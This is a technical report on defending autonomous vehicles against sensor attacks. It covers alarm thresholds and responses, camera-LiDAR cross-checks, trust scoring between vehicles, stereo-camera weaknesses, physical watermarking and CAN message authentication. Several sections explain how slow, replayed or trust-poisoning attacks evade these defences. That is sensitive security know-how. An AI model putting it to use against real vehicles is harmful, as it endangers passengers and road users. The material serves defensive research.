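| Discount the sensor | Mostly the other sensors | Slightly worse positioning | The discounted sensor may be the honest one |
| Roll back | A saved estimate and the trusted data since then | A brief loss of accuracy | The saved estimate may already be wrong |
| Run on a predicted signal | The motion model, heading and speed | An error that grows with distance | It works only for a short time |
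| Slow down | The remaining sensors | Delay, and traffic closing in from behind | The attack continues |
| Stop | A safe path to a safe place | Stranded passengers or a collision | The car may steer to the wrong place |

Because these consequences differ so much, one cumulative sum can have several thresholds. In the half-deviation example, the sum crosses a low threshold, set to give one false alarm an hour, when the error is 0.32 m. The vehicle could then cut the suspect sensor's gain to a tenth, which hardly disturbs the passengers and slows the drift from 0.05 to 0.005 m per second. When the sum reaches the stopping threshold, set to give one false alarm every 100,000 hours, the error is about 0.37 m instead of 0.78 m. This assumes that the residuals otherwise behave as before. In practice, a lower gain also makes the filter slower to follow the car's real movements, so the engineers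 would have to recalculate the stopping threshold.

#### Going back to trusted data

Discounting a sensor limits further damage but leaves the existing error in the estimate. To remove that error, the vehicle can save its estimate at regular intervals, along with the readings and commands that followed. After an alarm, it returns to an estimate saved before the suspected start of the attack and recalculates its present position without the suspect sensor. The last time the cumulative sum *S* was zero is a reasonable guess at when the shift began, though going back somewhat further is safer.

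Rolling back works less well the longer the alarm takes, because the recalculated position relies on heading and speed, whose errors add up. At 100 km/h, a heading error of 0.1° moves the calculated position sideways by about 0.05 m every second. This adds up to 0.6 m over the 12 seconds that the 1,000-hour alarm needs, as much as the error the attacker had caused, and to 4.4 m over 90 seconds. Rolling back therefore works only for attacks that the vehicle detects quickly, unless it has a very accurate heading or a second source of position.

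#### Driving on a predicted signal

The November study includes an unplanned test of this response. In one of its crude attacks, the lateral-offset signal was missing, so the filter relied on predictions of it while still receiving heading and turning rate. The simulated car spent about one second outside its lane, compared with more than nine under the slow attack. This suggests that, over about ten seconds, running without the signal is better than using a false one, but doesn't keep the car in its lane.

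The test made the response look better than it would in practice, because the filter used the same equations as the simulated car, the estimate was correct when the signal disappeared, and the speed was only 20 km/h. In a real attack, the estimate is already wrong when the alarm goes off, so the vehicle would first have to roll back to an earlier estimate.

#### Slowing down and stopping

Stopping can be unsafe because a car still relies on its estimate of where it is while it brakes. With a constant heading error, it drifts sideways by the stopping distance multiplied by the sine of that error. From 100 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 96 m, and a heading error of 1° causes a drift of 1.7 m. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² causes a drift of 0.84 m, which is still more than the 0.75 m that a 2 m wide car has on each side of a 3.5 m lane. From 20 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 4 m, and the same heading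 error causes a drift of 0.07 m.

The motorway test by Shen, Luo and colleagues showed that braking defeats few attacks if the car keeps steering by the false position. While it stops, the car therefore needs to steer by a reference that the attacker has not tampered with. If the only such reference is a camera that sees the lane, the car can stay in its lane while braking, but may not be able to detect whether there is a hard shoulder to pull onto.

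There is less evidence on responses than on alarms. Quinonez and colleagues left responses to future work, and their drone recovered its altitude because the attack ended; the alarm did not contribute to the recovery. An assessor should therefore test the whole sequence from the first false reading until the car is safe, and include runs with false alarms.

### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

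An attacker who wants to make a vehicle stop does not need to be stealthy, because anyone who can alter a sensor's data can set off its alarm with a series of absurd values. Someone outside the vehicle may be able to do this too, for example by transmitting false satellite signals near a busy road, and could affect many cars at once. If each car responds by braking hard in its lane, the attacker can use the defence to cause collisions.

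The added danger from a provoked alarm depends on the attacker. An attacker with malicious code in a LiDAR can already make a car brake for a false object, so provoking an alarm adds little to what they can do. It adds more for an attacker who can disturb one signal but cannot steer the car or create a convincing false object.

The responses earlier in the table offer some protection. If a disturbance affects only one of several position sources, the vehicle can discount that source and keep driving, stopping only when too little trustworthy data remains. When it stops, it can slow down gradually and leave the traffic lane if possible. Waiting for more evidence before braking also prevents some needless stops, but it gives a real attack time to add more error.

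Rough figures can help settle that trade-off. If one needless stop in a thousand leads to a collision, a false stop every 1,000 hours per car would cause between three and four collisions a year across the invented fleet. A false stop every 100,000 hours per car would cause about one collision every 27 years. A defender who expects hardly any attacks should choose the second setting and accept that the half-deviation attack then gains 0.18 m more before the car stops.

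Discounting a sensor is risky because a residual shows that two sources disagree but not which one is wrong. In the satellite attack on Apollo's filter, the filter rejected correct map matches because the attack had already moved its estimate. A cumulative alarm on the map matcher would have gone off too, and a vehicle that responded by discounting the map would have helped the attacker. The vehicle needs a third source, or another reason to trust one of the two more, before it discounts either.

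An attacker might also provoke a false alarm every few days until the operator raises the threshold or turns the alarm off, and then begin the slow attack. The operator should look for the cause of repeated false alarms in the logged residuals before changing a threshold. A harmless cause such as wind should also affect other cars on the same road. If the disturbance follows one car from place to place, the operator should inspect that car's sensors.

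## Making sensors check one another

When two sensors disagree, a vehicle needs further evidence before it discounts either. An extra sensor can supply it only if its data can change the result. Hallyburton and colleagues found that three trackers that combine camera and LiDAR data depend mainly on the LiDAR. EagerMOT performs within 8.5% of its usual level with LiDAR alone. DeepFusionMOT matches objects by their LiDAR detections first, and JMODT uses the camera mostly to enrich the LiDAR data. In vehicles that use such trackers, a camera adds some accuracy but can't make the tracker reject a false LiDAR object.

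### How one sensor outweighs another

The reason lies in the track score, the logarithm of the odds that a track is real. With each new frame, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a ratio: how likely the new data are if the object is real, divided by how likely they are if the track is a false alarm. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum:

> *L*(*k*) = *L*(*k*−1) + Δ*L*

A score of *L* means that the object is real with a probability of e^*L* / (1 + e^*L*). The change Δ*L* depends on whether the sensor detects something near the predicted position:

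> no matching detection: Δ*L* = log(1 − *P*)
>
> matching detection: Δ*L* = log(*P* × *g* / *f*)

*P* is the share of real objects that the sensor detects, *g* is the probability density of a real object's detection at that distance from the prediction, and *f* is the density of false detections. With two sensors, the tracker adds the changes from both.

Suppose the LiDAR detects 90% of real cars, with an uncertainty of 0.3 m in each direction, and produces one false detection per 1,000 m² in each frame. A detection exactly at the predicted position then adds 7.4 to the score. If the camera also detects 90% of real cars but finds nothing there, the missed detection subtracts 2.3. The score rises by 5.1 overall, so a track that started with a 50% probability of being a real car now has a probability of more than 99%.

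The earlier example of a false object assumed a gain of only 3 per detection. With a gain of 7.4, the camera would have to detect 99.94% of real cars in every frame for one miss to cancel one LiDAR detection. Detections of a real car add only about 6.4 on average because they scatter around the prediction, but an attacker can move a false car so smoothly that nearly every detection adds the full 7.4.

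Raising the penalty for a miss would help against false objects, but a camera's misses tend to be consecutive. Low sun can hide a real car from the camera for a second or more, and a tracker with a heavy penalty would then drop the car even though the LiDAR detects it clearly.

### An alarm for disagreement

Hallyburton and colleagues' first defence keeps a separate score for each sensor alongside the combined score. The tracker still confirms a track when the combined score passes a threshold, but marks it as invalid if the two sensors' scores differ by more than a second threshold.

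In the example, the LiDAR's score rises by 7.4 per frame and the camera's falls by 2.3, so the gap widens by 9.7. If the tracker confirms tracks at a combined score of 10 and allows a gap of up to 25, it confirms the false car after two frames and invalidates it after three. At ten frames a second, the planner receives the false car for a tenth of a second.

The gap can also widen without an attack. If both sensors detect a real car, and each detection adds 6.4 to the LiDAR score and 4 to the camera score, the gap passes 25 after 11 frames. The published formulas don't prevent this. Capping each score, for example at 15 and −15, could fix it. Both scores for the real car would soon reach the same cap, and the false car would still fail the check after five frames.

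The alarm works only if the camera detects nothing in the direction of the false object. After a line-of-sight shift, the false object lies in the same direction as a real car, so the camera's detection of that car supports it and both scores rise. Reverse replay partly benefits from the same effect.

### Tracking separately before combining

The second defence uses the camera to estimate distance as well. A neural network estimates each object's 3D position from a single image, using clues such as apparent size and surroundings. The vehicle runs one tracker on the camera's 3D detections and another on the LiDAR's, then combines their tracks.

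To combine them, it first pairs tracks that are close together in 3D. It then merges each pair by covariance intersection, a weighted average that stays valid even if the two estimates share some of their errors. Ordinary averaging assumes the errors are independent, so shared errors would make the merged estimate appear more certain than it is.

If an attacker shifts a car's LiDAR points from 30 m to 15 m, the car looks no bigger in the camera image, so the camera's track stays near 30 m and doesn't match the LiDAR track. This defence is weaker against small shifts. If the camera's distance estimate is typically wrong by 10%, it can't reliably reveal a shift from 30 m to 27 m.

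The table shows the share of scenes that each attack made unsafe, in the same test as for the unprotected designs.

| Attack | Disagreement monitor, KITTI | Disagreement monitor, nuScenes | Separate tracking, KITTI | Separate tracking, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 25% | 22% | 3% | 2% |
| Forward replay | 28% | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| Reverse replay | 17% | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| Object removal | 5% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
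| Line-of-sight shift | 35% | 41% | 0% | 1% |

Both defences improve on ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion, which had rates of 56% and 36% for the false object, and 60% and 57% for the line-of-sight shift. Separate tracking, which was designed to stop the shift, is clearly better against it than the monitor.

The paper's introduction gives lower rates than its table. It puts the false-object attack at under 20% with the monitor, but the measured rates are 25% and 22%. It also puts unsafe incidents at under 5% across all attacks with separate tracking, but on KITTI the two replays reached 8% and 14%. The 14% represents five of 36 scenes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 29%. The line-of-sight shift on KITTI has a measured rate of 0%, but if only 20 scenes had a suitable target, as the other results suggest, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

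A larger problem is that the safety test counted only false dangers, so a vehicle that tracked nothing would get the best possible score, 0%. Both defences discard objects on which the sensors disagree, and the test did not count any real objects lost this way.

### Invented or erased

When one sensor reports an object and the other doesn't, the attacker may have added a false object to the first sensor's data or removed a real one from the second's. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that both defences treat every such disagreement as a false object, so an attacker who erases a car from the LiDAR data can make the vehicle discard the camera's correct detection too.

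The cost shows in the number of missed tracks that each attack added per frame on KITTI:

| Attack | Ordinary fusion | Disagreement monitor | Separate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse replay | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Object removal | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Line-of-sight shift | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Ordinary fusion nearly eliminated the missed tracks that object removal caused in the LiDAR-only vehicle, but most of them returned with either defence. Both defences therefore reduce needless braking but increase the risk of hitting a real object. Separate tracking also misses somewhat more objects when there is no attack.

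Hallyburton and colleagues suggest that future versions could use statistical tests to recognise replay, and could look for inconsistencies in the data around a disputed object. Until such checks exist, keeping a disputed object on record and driving cautiously around it would be safer than deleting it.

A third sensor could resolve many of these disagreements. A car that the camera and radar both report is probably real even if the LiDAR shows an empty road, while a car that only the LiDAR reports is probably a false detection.

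### How many sensors are enough

Control theorists have worked out when extra sensors let a system recover its true state. They call a system *s*-sparse observable if the remaining readings still determine its state after any *s* sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) uses this idea to analyse attacks. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that, without noise, exact recovery from *k* compromised sensors is possible if and only if the system is 2*k*-sparse observable.

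The factor of two comes from having to identify the false sensors. Suppose three sensors each measure a car's lateral position, and one of them is compromised. They report 0.10 m, 0.10 m and 0.80 m. The car must be at 0.10 m, because a true position of 0.80 m would mean that two sensors were false. The condition holds because any one sensor can determine the position after the other two are removed. If two of the three could be compromised, either position would be possible.

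If a vehicle has only two sensors, such as a camera and a LiDAR, and one is compromised, the vehicle can detect that they disagree about an object but can't tell which one is right.

A car with five position sensors can tolerate two compromised ones. If three sensors report 0.10 m and two report 0.80 m, the car is at 0.10 m. If three were compromised, they could all report 0.80 m and outnumber the two genuine ones. No software can guarantee recovery once half or more of the sensors are compromised.

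These examples assume that each sensor can determine the position alone, which is rarely true in a car. Suppose the five sensors are three position sensors, a heading sensor and a turning-rate sensor. Removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, so the system can tolerate one compromised sensor. Removing four may leave only the turning-rate sensor, which doesn't show where the car is in its lane, so the system can't tolerate two. A system with two position sensors and one heading sensor can't tolerate even one. An assessor should therefore count the sensors that measure the quantity at risk, treating those that share a computer or network as one if an attacker there could falsify them all.

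Checking the condition means testing every combination of removed sensors. There are only ten combinations for five sensors of which one may be compromised, but 38,760 for 20 sensors of which three may be. The number of combinations also makes it hard to find the false sensors during operation, and *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a logic solver to speed up that search. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear systems that includes simple models of a car.

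Noise makes exact recovery impossible, and a slow attacker can stay within the noise. But three position sensors can limit the damage if the vehicle uses the middle reading. If the two genuine sensors report 0.10 m and 0.16 m, the middle reading lies between these values, whatever the third sensor reports. An average of the three would shift by a third of any falsification, however large.

The choice of which check to add can matter more than the number of checks. Chebolu and colleagues' crop data came from five sources, which an attacker could compromise in 31 possible combinations. Six of these allowed a harmful change that the alarm could not detect, at least when the change was small. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and adding another on planted area removed those as well. An engineer could do the same for a vehicle by finding the combinations of compromised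 sensors that could move the car out of its lane unnoticed, then adding the one measurement that exposes most of them.

### Checks between vehicles

Nearby vehicles can serve as extra sensors. In *WARNING* (Pratt School of Engineering, 2022), a Duke University article about the line-of-sight attack, Miroslav Pajic suggests that cars near each other should share some of their data. He argues that a physical attack is unlikely to affect many cars at once, and that a cyberattack is unlikely to hit them all because different brands may run different software. The second argument is weaker for a fleet of identical cars, or for brands that buy the same LiDAR.

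*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes such a check for raw LiDAR scans. For every obstacle, the vehicle calculates the area the obstacle occupies or hides from view, then checks what its neighbours measured there. If a neighbour has a clear view of the area and finds it empty, the obstacle is false. If a neighbour finds an obstacle missing from the vehicle's own scan, the vehicle treats the area as unsafe and steers around it.

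This method can therefore distinguish an invented object from an erased one, and it identified each type of attack correctly in the CARLA simulator. It assumes that at most one attack happens at a time, that laser spoofing affects only one LiDAR, and that the vehicles know their own positions. It also assumes that the neighbours' scans have not been falsified, so it does not protect against a compromised neighbour that sends false data directly to the vehicle.

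### Trust scores built up over time

Trust estimation addresses that risk by recording how often each vehicle's reports agree with the others'. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system in which vehicles and roadside sensors send their tracks, positions and fields of view to a central computer. The computer keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every participant and every tracked object.

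Each score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which depends on two running totals:

> trust = α / (α + β)

Agreement adds to α and contradiction adds to β. A report counts for more if it comes from a trusted participant, and a contradiction can count several times as much as an agreement. The field of view matters because a vehicle shouldn't lose trust for failing to report a car hidden behind a lorry. Both totals drift back towards their starting values over time, since an attack can begin at any moment. Less trusted participants have less influence on the combined picture.

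Hallyburton and Pajic tested this in simulated junctions with four participants. When one participant reported stationary false objects, the system removed 94% of the error that the attack added. When two participants reported false objects that moved at random, it removed 76% on average. When one participant concealed two real objects, the combined picture hardly changed because the others still saw them. The system still quickly identified the false reports.

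The second result is consistent with the rule that recovery is impossible once half the sensors are compromised, because the rule describes the worst case and the two attackers didn't coordinate. Each false object appeared in only one participant's data, so the others could contradict it. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated false reports are harder to identify unless strongly trusted participants contradict them. They also list false field-of-view reports as an untested weakness and note that the method fails where too few participants see the same area.

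#### One false report among many true ones

A patient attacker can also keep its average trust score high by mixing a few false reports with many correct ones. Suppose a compromised vehicle reports 20 objects per frame, 19 correctly and one falsely. If all reports count equally, its trust settles at about 0.95 however long the attack lasts. An honest vehicle that misses two distant cars out of 20 settles at 0.90. Counting each contradiction four times penalizes the honest vehicle more, lowering its trust to 0.69 and the attacker's to 0.83.

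In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this weakness and proposed a remedy called SABER. It keeps MATE's general score but adds a cumulative sum for each pairing of a vehicle and a nearby object. When the sum shows persistent contradictions, SABER gives that pairing its own trust score, calculated only from other vehicles' reports about the object. The lowest of these scores then limits the vehicle's overall trust, so correct reports about other objects can't compensate for a persistent false one.

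They used simulated scenes with three to five vehicles that shared lists of detected objects. One vehicle falsified a single object for ten frames.

| Attack | Attackers flagged, MATE | Honest vehicles flagged, MATE | Attackers flagged, SABER | Honest vehicles flagged, SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real object removed | 97% | 15% | 90% | 3% |
| False object added | 11% | 10% | 100% | 6% |

MATE did little better than chance at any threshold at detecting vehicles that added a false object. With its penalty for contradictions multiplied by four, it flagged 36% of the attackers but also 32% of the honest vehicles. One reason is that the attacker's own reports increased MATE's trust in the false object. SABER excludes the vehicle being assessed from the comparison. Without that exclusion, and at the same threshold, SABER flagged none of the vehicles that added an object.

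SABER suits slow attacks because it needs repeated contradictions about the same object. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee detection if an attack lasts only one or two frames or keeps switching targets. If only one honest vehicle can see the object, the disagreement may remain unresolved, as it does between two sensors. The false-alarm rate is still too high for everyday use, because each case covered only the 20 frames up to the end of the attack, and a car would go through thousands of periods that long in a month.

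#### Turning trust against an honest vehicle

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, shows that an attacker can exploit trust scores without sending any false data. In the attack, called TrustFlip, the attacker places a physical object on the road that LiDAR detectors recognise from some directions but not from others. One honest vehicle fails to detect the object while its neighbours do, so the system lowers that vehicle's trust score.

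In simulated scenes, MATE wrongly distrusted the targeted vehicle in up to 88% of cases, compared with 13% when the object was an ordinary car. In scenes recorded by real vehicles, with the object's LiDAR points added afterwards, the rates were 55% and 28%. The 28% rate without an attack suggests that ordinary sensor errors already cause much false distrust. Excluding an honest vehicle also removes what only that vehicle can see. A standard accuracy score for the combined detections fell by up to 6 percentage points across all scenes, and by up to 13 in scenes selected to favour the attacker.

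Preparing the object required full knowledge of the detector and the trust system. The researchers also measured full-size prototypes with a real LiDAR, but everything was stationary, so they haven't shown that the attack works in traffic.

Their results suggest that reacting strongly to a dispute over one object helps a trust system catch subtle false reports, but also makes it easier for an attacker to discredit an honest vehicle. SABER reacts more strongly to such disputes than MATE does, so it may be more vulnerable to TrustFlip.

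As a partial remedy, each vehicle can first check its own data and mark any doubtful area as uncertain. The system then leaves that area out of the trust calculation. It also excludes that vehicle's data for the area from the combined picture, so a malicious vehicle gains little by marking its own false object as uncertain. With this change, the 88% fell to 29%.

### Stereo cameras as a check on LiDAR

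A stereo camera checks the LiDAR's distances without relying on other vehicles. It takes two images from slightly different positions and measures how far each point shifts between them:

> distance = *F* × *B* / shift

*F* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the distance between the cameras. With *F* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 0.3 m, a car 30 m away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images, and one 15 m away shifts by 20. These cameras would easily expose a false LiDAR reading that placed the car at 15 m instead of 30 m. At 60 m the shift is only 5 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance to 50 or 75 m, so the check works best at short range.

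In 2022, Pajic's group proposed using stereo cameras to catch the line-of-sight attack. In the Pratt School of Engineering article, Spencer Hallyburton said that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether stereo and LiDAR data agree and what to do if they don't. Full protection would also require several stereo cameras around the vehicle.

Later research found weaknesses in stereo vision itself. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported in September 2026 that stripes and other repeated patterns can make an object seem much closer or farther away. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger braking.

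This happens because the software measures the shift by finding the same detail in both images, and a repeating pattern can match in more than one place. If the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, a match 10 pixels further along fits equally well, and the software may report 15 m instead of 30 m. An ordinary striped fence can have the same effect.

Repeating a simple pattern isn't always enough to mislead a car. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a simple repeated patch 7 m away, and it appeared at 7.1 m. The University of Florida article gives no success rates, so it's hard to judge how often an arbitrary pattern would mislead a car. More carefully designed patterns can be more effective. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered whole objects with a texture that blended them into the background, which led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

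Tampering with the camera can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera made a surface 21 m away appear about 2 m away, even though the other lens was clean.

The 2022 proposal still has some use against an attacker inside the LiDAR. Such an attacker can't paint stripes on other cars, and could defeat the check only if the stereo camera showed the same wrong distance as the LiDAR at the same moment. A pattern on the road would usually create a disagreement between the two sensors rather than hide one.

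That disagreement becomes dangerous if the vehicle handles it badly, for example by discarding every object on which its camera and LiDAR disagree. A pattern on a real car's bumper could then make the vehicle discard that car, even though the LiDAR had measured its distance correctly. An outsider could therefore hide a car without tampering with the LiDAR.

The Florida researchers changed conventional stereo software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong distance, and they modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested this approach in simulation and on a real vehicle. For a cross-check with LiDAR, the stereo software should also report the ambiguity, so that the vehicle treats the camera as having no reliable distance for that area and does not count it as evidence against the LiDAR.

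## Using secrets and authentication that the attacker cannot read or copy

Cross-checking a sensor requires a second source that the attacker does not control. A vehicle without such a source can still test the sensor by making small, unpredictable movements and checking that the readings reflect them.

*Dynamic Watermarking-based Defense of Transportation Cyber-physical Systems* (Ko, Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2019) uses a small example to show why monitoring sensor reports is not enough. A controller tries to hold one quantity at zero. The attacker knows the design, ignores the real sensor and reports the output of a simulation with its own random noise. A healthy system could have produced the same reports, so no test of them can expose the attack. Because the controller reacts to the simulation, the variance of the real quantity rises by two thirds.

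### A random signal in the commands

Physical watermarking adds something random that the attacker's simulation or recording lacks. The controller adds a small secret random number *e* to each command *u*. For a single quantity *y*, the next reading is then

> *y*(*k*+1) = *a y*(*k*) + *b* [*u*(*k*) + *e*(*k*)] + *w*(*k*+1)

where *a* and *b* describe how the vehicle responds and *w* is noise. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) sets out, the defender subtracts everything predictable, including the watermark:

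> *r*(*k*+1) = *y*(*k*+1) − *a y*(*k*) − *b* [*u*(*k*) + *e*(*k*)]

With genuine readings, *r* contains only noise, so the product *e* × *r* averages zero. A replayed reading contains the response to an old watermark instead of the current one, so the average product becomes −*b* times the variance of *e*, which a running sum can detect.

A larger watermark reveals a replay sooner but makes the vehicle less steady. The table shows this trade-off for the system in Ko and colleagues' example, with ten readings a second. A replay counts as detected when the expected sum of the products is three standard deviations from normal.

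| Watermark's spread, relative to the noise | Increase in the variance of the real quantity | Replayed readings until detection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 900 | 90 s |
| 0.2 | 4% | 225 | 23 s |
| 0.5 | 25% | 36 | 3.6 s |
| 1 | 100% | 9 | 0.9 s |

Halving the added variance doubles the detection time. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) finds a similar relation in a more general setting, where the control cost and a lower bound on detectability both grow in proportion to the watermark's variance. Its numerical example uses a watermark that raises the control cost by 40%, probably far more than a carmaker would accept. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) optimises the watermark's size, weighing lost control performance against detection.

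### Tests on model vehicles

Most vehicle experiments use a version called dynamic watermarking, which checks both the correlation with the watermark and the spread of the residual. Ko and colleagues tested it on remote-controlled cars whose positions came from ten cameras every 100 milliseconds. In one test, the first of three cars driving in a line stopped, the attacker replayed its earlier positions, and the cars behind ran into each other. A collision-avoidance module didn't help because it received the same false positions. With watermarking, the system detected the replay and halted the cars in time.

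These tests show that the method can work on moving vehicles, but they give little information about how quickly it works. Ko and colleagues describe the delay only as shorter than the headway between the cars. They also added artificial noise, because air drag and road friction hardly affect such light cars. Members of the group later used the method on a full-size Lincoln MKZ research car, where it detected an attack and stopped the car.

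Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the method to changing speeds and bends. They drove a one-tenth-scale rover around a 38.8 m track at up to 1.8 m/s and began a replay attack after 15 seconds. Averaged over 20 attacked runs, the test value stayed above its threshold as the attack continued. The threshold allowed one false alarm in 500 checks.

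The rover's watermark was large, with random changes to the steering angle and speed that had standard deviations of about 4° and 0.14 m/s. A companion simulation of a full-size car used only 0.1 mm of noise in the measured position, while satellite positioning is accurate to centimetres at best. By the rule behind the table, ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many readings, so neither result gives a realistic detection time for a passenger car.

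The most recent figures come from a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) replayed old camera images to the robot's controller. A neural network predicted how each watermarked command should change a compressed version of the image. The method detected 29 of 30 replays, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, but it detected none without the watermark. It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, and a car would need a far lower rate.

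In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the person in 20 of 30 attacked runs. It never came that close when it responded to the alarm by stopping, using joint sensors that the attacker couldn't falsify.

A watermark can also protect data received from other vehicles. *Resilient Control of Platooning Networked Robotic Systems via Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) simulates a line of vehicles that share their measurements. Each vehicle checks the others' reports for the effect of its own watermark. After an alarm, the vehicles stop using shared data and keep larger gaps, which uses somewhat more fuel but is much safer than an emergency stop.

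### Attacks that leave the watermark intact

Porter, Dey and colleagues prove that, in their attack model, the correlation test detects an attack only if the attacker removes or rescales the true reading. This limit is important for slow attacks. An attacker who adds a separate false part to the true reading leaves the watermark's response in place. For example, if the attacker adds 0.30 m to a true offset of 0.10 m, every small movement caused by the watermark still appears in the data. The check on the residual's spread may catch the addition, but an ordinary residual monitor makes much the same check.

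*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) compared dynamic watermarking with three ordinary alarms in simulation and on a Segway robot. Watermarking exposed attacks that the other alarms missed. However, an attacker who avoided triggering an alarm could cause about as much estimation error with watermarking as with the others.

Ko and colleagues' mathematical guarantee leaves a similar gap. If the actuators are uncompromised, the watermark stays secret and the readings pass both tests forever, the attacker's distortion has zero average power. But if a position reading jumps by 0.5 m once and then follows the car's movements exactly, the jump counts as a single distortion. Its average power over an endless drive is zero, although the position stays 0.5 m wrong. A slow attacker can spread the jump over many readings to avoid a sudden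 large residual.

The lane-keeping attack by ud din and Ahmed would probably survive a watermark for the same reason. It builds each false offset from recent genuine readings and the steering command, so the false signal also responds to the watermark.

An attacker who can read the watermarked command can simulate the right response, even without the genuine sensor reading. Adding the watermark inside the steering actuator's computer keeps it out of the command sent over the network. This helps less if the attacker can also read the car's turning rate, which reflects the small movements the watermark causes. In laboratory tests, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017) found that an attacker who learned from the data evaded a watermark with fixed statistics. A watermark with changing statistics detected that attacker better, but an attacker who had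 identified the system's parameters stayed below the detection threshold most of the time.

Data about surrounding objects is even harder to protect this way. If the watermark changes the vehicle's speed by 0.05 m/s for a tenth of a second, the distance to a car ahead changes by 5 mm. That is much smaller than the 0.3 m LiDAR detection error in the earlier tracking example, and the other driver's braking also changes the distance unpredictably. A replay of the whole scene might still be detectable, because all the stationary objects should shift together when the vehicle moves. However, an attacker who adds one false car to live data can make it shift with them.

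Marazzi, Longari and colleagues instead put a watermark into the LiDAR data to reveal tampering, and report that it works within real-time limits. The watermark does not depend on the vehicle's movements, but it can protect the data only after the system adds it.

### Secretly changing how the vehicle responds

A defender can also vary the system itself. Suppose the steering computer secretly switches the response *b* between 95% and 105% of its normal value. If a replayed reading dates from a time with the other setting, the residual becomes

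> *r*(*k*+1) = *w*(*k*+1) + [*b*(old) − *b*(*k*)] *u*(*k*)

In a bend where steering normally changes the reading by ten times the noise, the mismatch is as large as the noise. On a straight road, *u* is close to zero, so the variation reveals almost nothing. An added watermark works both in bends and on straight roads.

Secretly varying the system's parameters mainly helps against attackers who rely on an exact model. Ko and colleagues cite earlier work that exposes zero-dynamics attacks by changing these parameters. In the covert attack that Eslami and colleagues simulated, the only trace was a small difference between the attacker's model and the car, which secret variation should enlarge. The variation has to affect how the car moves in response to commands, so changing the controller settings alone is not enough.

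Two related designs add randomness to the control loop. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) combines added noise with randomly dropped commands, and *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) adds a randomly delayed copy of the state estimate to the command. Both analyse general linear control systems, so they give no detection times for a car. Few engineers would accept randomly dropped steering commands, and dropping too many commands can make the control cost grow without limit.

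Variation fails in much the same cases as a watermark. An attacker who reads live commands and sensors can learn the new response, and an attacker who only adds an error to the true reading does not need to know it. Variation also has little effect on data about other road users.

### Protecting messages on the internal network

Message authentication protects against additions as well as replays. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code, or tag, from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can't change the lateral offset and produce a matching tag, and the counter lets the receiver detect old messages. Authentication would therefore stop the attacker that ud din and Ahmed describe.

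That attacker could still block the message, but in the November simulation this did far less harm and was easy to detect.

Authentication doesn't hide the data, so an intruder can still record the traffic and learn from it. Encryption makes the values unreadable without a key, which also keeps a watermark in the steering command secret. Encryption alone does not reliably prevent alteration, because some methods let an attacker change a message without being able to read it. Monitoring equipment on the network also needs the keys to check the signals.

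If a sensor and five computers share one key, an intruder in any of the five can send false readings that appear to come from the sensor. Using a separate key for each computer limits this but requires more tags or more complex key management.

#### Bandwidth and older vehicles

A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data. If the offset, heading and turning rate take 2 bytes each, the remaining 2 bytes can't fit a shortened 3-byte tag and a 1-byte counter, so those need a second message. At a thousand readings a second, the original messages already take up at least 22% of a 500-kilobit-per-second network, and the second set doubles that. The newer CAN FD format holds up to 64 bytes, which largely removes this problem.

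Even a 3-byte tag is strong enough against a slow attack. A random guess succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts, or once every 4.7 hours at a thousand attempts a second. The attacker needs thousands of accepted messages in a row, and a receiver would detect millions of rejected ones.

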